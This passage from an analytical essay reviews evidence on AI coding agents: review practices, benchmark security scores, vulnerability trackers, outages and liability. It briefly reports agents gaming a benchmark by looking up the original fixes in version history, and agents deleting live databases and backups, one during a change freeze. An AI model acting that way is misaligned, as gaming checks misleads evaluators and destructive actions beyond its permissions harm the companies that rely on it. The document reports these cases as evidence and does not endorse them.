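*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compared 2,275 merged agent PRs with the same number of human ones. It identified bug fixes by words such as "bug" and "crash", then traced the repaired lines to the commits that had introduced them. Agent PRs were slightly less likely to contain such a commit, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of the four stages of the projects' development, and even there it was negligible.

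All of these counts leave out faults that nobody has noticed. In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) ran an automatic code checker on 1,210 merged bug fixes written by agents. Most of the new problems it found were structural; bugs were rarer but often severe. Such problems can stay in a project for months without causing a revert or a repair.

### Comparing code that people read with code they didn't

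Agents seem to do about as well as people on most of these measures, but this doesn't show whether anyone should read their code. In all of these studies, each group includes both changes that somebody read and changes that nobody read. The comparison could look the same even if reading had prevented half of the faults in agent code.

*LGTM! Characteristics of Auto-Merged LLM-based Agentic PRs* (2026), which Dautovi and Wu cite, comes closer to the right comparison. Branco, Canelas and colleagues examined agent PRs that projects had merged automatically, without review. These PRs were smaller and more focused than others, and maintainers were wary of auto-merging changes that deleted existing code. Projects tended to auto-merge either all of their agent PRs or none, and more mature projects favored none.

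Agarwal and colleagues report which changes projects auto-merge, but not how the code fares afterward. Their findings show why simply comparing auto-merged code with reviewed code would not isolate the effect of skipping review. Auto-merged code might need fewer fixes only because the changes were small, or more fixes because the projects were immature. But they also found projects that merge some agent PRs with review and some without, so researchers could at least compare the two within the same project.

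Differences between agents also don't establish the effect of supervision. Rahman and colleagues call Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code "supervised assistants", because a developer normally starts and reviews their work, and contrast them with the more autonomous Devin. The assistants' code changed later than human code, with a hazard ratio of 0.76, while Devin's ratio was 0.95. However, these labels describe how companies offer the products, not whether anyone supervised a particular PR. Among PRs merged after mid-May 2025, Devin's code also changed later than human code.

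Kraishan's figures show the opposite pattern. About half of Copilot's PRs had a recorded review, compared with 5.4% of Codex's, but Copilot's revert rate was twice as high. The two agents worked on different tasks in different projects, so this comparison doesn't show that review causes reverts.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues come closest to answering the question. They compared agent PRs that later needed a verified fix with those that didn't. Across all projects, the PRs that needed a fix had spent less time under review and received fewer reviews and comments. Both differences were small, but they are consistent with review preventing faults.

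Within individual projects, the pattern for comments reversed. Among PRs that touched a similar number of files, those with ten times as many reviews and comments had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix, and those with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds. Time under review made no significant difference. This is probably because difficult changes take more attempts, attract more discussion and still go wrong more often. A new refund system, for example, is more likely than a spelling correction both to get many comments and to need a fix. Neither result shows how the same changes would have turned out if nobody had read the code.

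In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues found that projects merged 68.4% of the agent PRs reviewed only by people and 45.2% of those reviewed only by automated reviewers. In *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026), Nachuma and Zibran found that agent PRs with at least one review were also more likely to be merged than those with none. They suggest that reviewers choose to spend time on changes that look viable. Neither result shows how the merged code performed.

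### A company where human review declined

The best available evidence on reducing human review comes from one company's records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 PRs by 802 developers at a business software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged PRs per engineer. By the end of the study period, the company attributed about 90% of its PRs to AI.

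The number of PRs grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of PRs with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Because PRs with no human review went from 11% to 32% of a total that had itself tripled, the company was producing about nine times as many of them as before.

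Yet reverts declined slightly as a share of PRs. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written PR, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same codebase. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Their study is more relevant to current practice than the AIDev studies because it includes models released in early 2026.

But a company-wide revert rate can hide a problem among unreviewed PRs. Suppose a company reverts 2% of the PRs that a person reviewed and 3% of the others. If the share of PRs without human review rises from 11% to 32%, the overall revert rate rises only from 2.11% to 2.32%. Better models or a few hundred extra trivial PRs could cancel out that increase, even though unreviewed PRs would be reverted 50% more often than reviewed ones.

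He and colleagues had no data on incidents or maintainability, and they did not compare what later happened to PRs with and without human review. Automated reviewers also examined most of the code by the end. The result is therefore more encouraging for a company that replaces some human review with machine review than for a developer who relies on tests alone.

### What a direct test would need

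A company of this size could settle much of the question with an experiment. It would take agent changes that had passed their tests, send a random half to a human reader, who could reject or correct them as usual, and merge the rest unread. Both groups would then have a similar mix of changes, from refund systems to spelling corrections, which the existing studies lack.

The experiment would have to be fairly large because verified fixes are uncommon. Suppose 3.7% of the unread changes needed a verified fix within 30 days, about the rate for agents in Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' comparison. If reading the code halved that rate, the company would need about 1,200 changes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If reading prevented a quarter of the fixes, it would need about 5,700 in each. The company in He and colleagues' study averaged about 7,000 PRs a month, so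 it could have gathered the larger sample in under two months.

Thirty days would be too short to test Horthy's claim that agents begin to struggle with a codebase after three to six months. Randomly assigning single changes to be read or left unread would also understate the value of knowing the code, because what developers learn from the changes they read helps them when an unread one breaks. To measure that value, the company would have to assign whole programs instead and follow them for a year.

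## Security flaws, production failures and who answers for them

Security flaws are especially likely to be missing from counts of reverts and fixes, because nobody may notice one until an attacker uses it. Suppose the agent builds pages where the online shop's customers can see their past orders, and the address of each page ends in the order number. The agent's test logs in as Ana, opens her order, number 1001, and passes because the page lists the right goods. But when Ben logs in and changes the number in the address to 1001, he sees Ana's order and her home address.

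The test checks that customers can do what the specification describes. A security test has to check that they can't do things they shouldn't, and nobody wrote those things down. A test that expects the shop to refuse when Ben asks for order 1001 would expose the flaw, but someone has to think of writing it.

Rare faults also matter more when an attacker is looking for them. A pricing fault that affects one order in a million will reach few customers, but an attacker who finds the one input in a million that opens the customer database can send it repeatedly.

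### Features that people first got wrong

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark that scores function and security separately. Its 186 tasks come from open-source Python projects in which a developer wrote a feature insecurely and the project later fixed it. Each task starts from the version before the fix, with the feature removed, and an agent has to write the feature again from a description of what it should do. The benchmark includes a task only if the original insecure code passed the functional tests but failed the security tests, and the fixed code passed both.

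SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code on 57.0% of the tasks, the highest rate of any agent tested, but its code was both working and secure on 11.8%. About 106 of its solutions worked and 22 of those were secure, so a developer who relied on the functional tests would have merged about 84 insecure solutions. None of the 12 combinations of agent and model produced code that was both working and secure on more than 12.9% of the tasks.

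One task asked for a function that checks passwords in Django, a toolkit for building websites. When an account had no usable password, the agent's code returned immediately, so an attacker could time the replies to learn which usernames exist. The secure version does dummy work first so that every reply takes about the same time. The function's answers were all correct, so a test of them would pass, and a reader would need to know about timing attacks to spot the flaw.

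These results do not show that agents write less secure code than people. The people who first wrote these features would score zero, because the researchers chose only features whose original versions had security flaws. Those flaws also got past any review the projects had at the time. The 11.8% figure is not a rate for everyday work either. If one change in 20 were as sensitive as these, and four-fifths of the agents' working versions had a flaw, about 4 changes in 100 would be insecure.

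Endor Labs, which sells software security tools, has rerun an extended SusVibes with newer models. It had to add a check for cheating because some agents looked up the original fix in the project's version history. *Is AI Coding Safe?* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 in the Cursor editor wrote working code for 84.4% of the tasks but working and secure code for only 7.8%. The company's leaderboard, *AI Code Security Benchmark*, gives 84.9% and 11.2% for what appears to be the same run, so differences of a few points mean little. *GPT-5.5 Sets a New Code Security Record with Cursor, not Codex* (Plate, 2026) reported a record security score of 23.5% in April 2026. Security scores have roughly doubled since the original study, but more than three-quarters of the tasks still end without a secure solution.

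### What newer models leave out

A second benchmark, LSCBench, covers seven programming languages and more recent models. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) turned 150 real vulnerabilities into 450 tasks by asking for each piece of code as a function, a whole file and a larger part of the program. The six models tested wrote working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that both worked and was secure for 25.1%.

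Like SusVibes, LSCBench contains only tasks with a known flaw to avoid, and its makers favored difficult tasks. Several of the makers work for Alibaba, whose model Qwen3.8-Max drafted the specifications and helped write many of the tests. Qwen3.8-Max was also one of the models tested, and it ranked in the middle.

In one task, the model Kimi K3 had to write code that imports data from uploaded archives in YAML, a common text format. It wrote 33 checks of its own, and found and fixed a fault with corrupt archives. Its code then passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. The YAML loader it chose creates any program objects specified in an uploaded file, which can let an attacker run code on the server. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the same library's safe loader and passed both sets of tests. The flaw is in one line of a 207-line file. Someone reading the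 code would probably notice it if they knew the library, but probably not otherwise.

The models did much better with some kinds of weakness than others. The table shows the share of the six models' attempts that both worked and were secure.

| Kind of weakness | What secure code has to do | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| Memory errors | Check that data fits in the space reserved for it | 34.3% |
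| File handling | Keep file names from leading outside the permitted folder | 24.3% |
| Injection | Stop a user's input from running as a command | 23.9% |
| Access control | Decide who may do what | 18.3% |
| Forged requests from the server | Refuse to fetch addresses an outsider shouldn't reach | 2.4% |
| Information exposure | Decide which data to withhold | 0.7% |

The 0.7% is a single success in 144 attempts. Wu and colleagues attribute the pattern to what the agent can see. A careful programmer checks that data fits in memory as part of writing good code, and a good agent does this unasked. But the agent can't learn from the code which details of an order a courier may see. Someone has to think about how people will use the program and how an attacker might misuse it.

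Three of the four models that the researchers reran did much better with one added sentence asking for code that was secure as well as functional. GPT-5.6 Sol's combined score rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, and two other models gained more than 15 points, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only one. The share of working code hardly changed. Such a sentence is therefore worth adding when nobody reads the code, though most tasks still ended without a secure solution, and the two weakest categories stayed near the bottom.

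On SusVibes, by contrast, even naming the exact type of weakness raised Claude 4 Sonnet's combined score only from 11.8% to 15.1%, or about six more tasks. That model was older, and its instructions already included a general security reminder, so the hint could add less.

If the shop's specification states that customers may see only their own orders, an agent can code and test that rule like any other requirement. But it is hard to list such rules before anyone has broken one.

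*SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared how GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.5 35B, a model that writes much less secure code, approached SusVibes tasks for which both had written working code. Qwen planned and tested for the hidden security problem less than half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, and tended to stop once the functional tests passed.

Where GPT-5.6 Sol included more of the relevant security controls than Qwen, its code was also more often secure, with a correlation of 0.65. The correlation for security testing was only 0.19, so differences in testing were associated with about 3% of the variation in results. Having an agent write more security tests may therefore achieve little unless the agent also writes different code.

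Veracode, another security vendor, runs its own tests on different tasks, so its percentages aren't comparable with those above. The average security pass rate in its 2026 report was 56%, up from 55% a year earlier (Trent, 2026, *AI-Generated Code Is Still Insecure (and Getting Faster)*). The best model that summer, GPT-5.5, reached 68%. At the end of October, *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that Claude and GPT-6 had taken the lead and that progress was slow.

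### Counting published vulnerabilities

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* counts public reports of security flaws that AI-written code introduced, including entries in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list. It found 78 between May 2025 and 24 March 2026, and 43 of them were of high or critical severity. Disclosures rose from six in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*.

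According to Georgia Tech SSLab's *About Vibe Security Radar*, the tracker starts from the commit that repaired a flaw and uses the project's history to find the commit that introduced the faulty lines. It then checks that commit for traces of an AI tool, such as a label naming the tool as co-author. Finally, a language model judges whether the commit caused the flaw.

The 78 cases are 0.17% of the 46,831 security reports that the tracker scanned, but that percentage is a poor measure of how often agents cause flaws. Only 24% of the reports, about 11,200, included a fix that could be used to trace the cause. The tracker also misses closed-source programs, tools that leave no trace and developers who remove the traces. Hanqing Zhao, who works on the tracker, told The Register that the count, then 74, was a lower bound and that the true number was probably five to ten times higher, or 370 to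 740 (*Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*).

The monthly rise is also hard to interpret because agents wrote more code over that period, more of it may have carried labels, and people may have looked harder for flaws. Researchers would need to know how much of the scanned code agents wrote to calculate a rate. They would also need to know which faulty commits a person had read to judge test-only review, and the tracker doesn't record that.

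*The Quiet Contributions* (2026) found that 98.53% of agents' "silent" pull requests, those that drew no discussion, left the number of vulnerabilities in the project unchanged. This is compatible with the poor benchmark scores, because most changes don't touch anything an attacker could use. A pull request that removed one flaw and added another would also count as unchanged.

### Whether a reader would have caught the fault

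OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people run on their own machines and control through chat apps, has had more than 300 security reports. Hanqing Zhao told The Register that it appears to have been "heavily vibe-coded", but most of the AI traces are gone, so his group could confirm only about 20 cases. Two of the confirmed flaws, both in code that carries Claude Code's label, show how differently tests and readers can perform.

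One flaw was in the part of OpenClaw that connects to Synology Chat. An owner can restrict who may send the agent commands by listing the people allowed. In two versions of the program, if the owner turned on this restriction but left the list empty, anyone could send commands. A test with one person on the list and one person off it would have missed the flaw, but a test with an empty list would have caught it. Mutation testing could have revealed the missing test, because no test would fail if the rule for empty lists were deleted. Someone reading the code might also have caught the flaw, since "if the list is empty, allow" looks odd in a security check.

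The other flaw was in the connection to Feishu, a workplace chat service. OpenClaw accepted a sender if either their fixed account ID or their display name matched an entry on the permitted list. Feishu users can change their display names, so an attacker could get in by using a permitted ID as their name. Tests with honest senders would pass. A reader would probably have noticed the flaw only if they knew this about Feishu, and the Microsoft study suggests that reviewers without such knowledge give shallower feedback. Mistakes like these would be especially serious in access-control software, which StrongDM sells.

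Some flaws would probably have escaped an ordinary reader as well. The tracker attributes one in wolfSSL, an encryption library, to code from the agent Devin. An attacker with physical access to certain small chips could disturb them at the right moment and expose secret keys. Finding this flaw by reading the code takes an expert in hardware attacks.

The tracker does not establish who read the code or what tests existed at the time for any of these three flaws. The cases show which checks could have caught the flaws, but they do not show that not reading the diff caused them.

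Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, recounts that the Financial Times linked outages in Amazon's shop in March 2026 to AI-assisted changes. Amazon replied that AI-written code had caused none of them. Both accounts could be true, because an engineer who follows an AI tool's bad advice about changing a setting has made an AI-assisted change without using any AI-written code. Whether reading a diff would have helped depends on what the engineer changed.

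Woodruff also mentions two agents that deleted companies' live databases. One did so in July 2025 during a ban on changes, and the other deleted a database and its backups within nine seconds in April 2026. Both agents acted directly on running systems, so there was no diff for a reviewer to reject before the damage. People often cite such cases against unread code, but limits on what an agent may delete would have protected the companies better than code review.

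### The outages of November 2026

*Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) describes several of the outages that hit American companies and agencies within a week in mid-November 2026. Microsoft's Exchange Online left 450 million users without email for nearly a day. A fault involving a router at the Federal Aviation Administration led to more than 12,000 flight cancellations. Some applications used by United Airlines pilots went down for half an hour, and an internal National Security Agency network also failed. Officials ruled out cyberattacks.

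Woodruff used the outages to warn about unreviewed AI-generated code, but he conceded that nobody could trace any of them to such code. Microsoft said AI agents had nothing to do with its failure.

AI does seem to have contributed in another way. Models now find security flaws very quickly, and companies hurry to fix them before attackers find them too. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner told Forlini (2026, *'A failure of implementation'*) that badly applied patches had played a part in the NSA and bank outages. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) repeats a similar account from the Washington Sun, which relied on three anonymous sources. Microsoft's monthly update in October fixed about 1,400 security flaws, up from about 170 a year earlier.

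These reports don't establish who or what wrote the patches, or whether anyone read them. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff don't always have time to test every update fully, which is also a problem for test-only review. This explanation doesn't cover every case, since the FAA had a router problem and nobody has publicly given a full cause for the NSA's outage.

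Microsoft's failure is the best documented, and Woodruff summarizes the company's account. In July, Microsoft released a fix for the servers that connect users to its online services. The fix contained a bug that made servers lock up under a particular kind of load, which didn't occur for three months. In November, Teams traffic moved onto servers shared with email while nearly 14% of their capacity was out of use. When the American working day began, servers started to fail, and their traffic shifted to the remaining servers and overloaded them too. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding.

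Someone reading the code would have struggled to foresee that combination, and so would someone writing an ordinary test. The case also complicates Osmani's advice to weigh how easily a team can undo a change. Microsoft could probably have withdrawn its fix within minutes in July, but by November the change was months old, so withdrawing it was no longer a remedy. A team that stops reading code because it believes it can always restore the old version is protected only while the change is recent.

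### What engineering leaders report

In the survey by the debugging company Undo, 81% of the engineering leaders said their organization had had a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. Stokel-Walker adds that more than nine in ten had seen code reach production with serious defects, poor optimization or faults that tests had missed. These answers, too, are managers' beliefs rather than findings from investigations.

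The 81% would also be unsurprising if AI caused few of the incidents. Suppose each company has ten incidents in six months, and AI-written code has a 15% chance of being involved in any one of them. Each company then has a 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or 80%, chance of at least one AI-linked incident. A large company that uses AI for half of its code could answer yes even if that code fails much less often than the rest. It would be more useful to survey companies on how many incidents came from each kind of code and how much of each kind they had.

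Woodruff cites a Faros AI analysis of about 22,000 developers, in which production incidents per pull request rose 242.7% on teams that used AI heavily, to about 3.4 times the earlier rate. This is much worse than the result at the company where reverts fell slightly while human review declined, but incidents and reverts measure different things. Teams that adopt AI quickly may also take more risks in other ways, and the figure doesn't separate code that people read from code they didn't.

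### Who is responsible when nobody read the code

If Ben sees Ana's address, Ana will complain to the shop, whether a person or an AI wrote the page. If the shop bought the software from a company that never read the code, it is less clear who ultimately bears the cost. Stanford Law School finds gaps in liability, disclosure and contracts, using StrongDM's method as its example.

Product liability, professional licensing and contractual warranties are the usual ways to hold someone responsible for software. According to Stanford Law School, none of them was designed for software that no human has reviewed. The analysis doesn't settle who would be responsible if an access system failed because of an error that nobody saw. It might be the engineers who designed the factory, the company whose model wrote the code or the company that sold the product.

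It may overstate how much changes when nobody reads the code. General rules can apply to unread code without mentioning it, and a seller that promised to keep strangers out has broken that promise if they get in, however it checked the software. But the seller has different evidence that it took care. It can't point to an engineer who examined and approved the code, though it might show that the program had passed thousands of scenarios. Somebody would then have to decide whether that was enough, and the benchmark results are a reason to ask whether any of those scenarios involved an attacker.

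Disclosure raises a similar problem. A factory could truthfully tell a customer that agents wrote its product's code and other agents tested it against copies of the services it connects to. Stanford Law School argues that most buyers, auditors and regulators have no way to judge whether this is acceptable. No audit method exists for software tested against such copies, and purchasing checklists don't cover whether the coding and testing agents share blind spots. A buyer could still ask, for example, which parts a person has read, which attacks the vendor has tried and how often earlier versions have failed.

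Vendors still supply software "as is" and limit their liability if it fails, under contracts worded much as they were when people wrote and reviewed every line. According to Stanford Law School, this undermines vendors who also ask customers to trust their new methods. It suggests that a confident vendor could instead offer a warranty tied to the scenarios it tests or to how closely its copies of services match the real ones.

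No vendor had done so when the analysis appeared. Insurers had no category for software made without human review, and investors might see such a warranty as a liability the company had taken on voluntarily. Under the usual terms, the customer carries most of the risk. If the shop pays $5,000 a year for its software and the contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees, the shop has to pay $195,000 of the $200,000 that the leak of customers' addresses costs.
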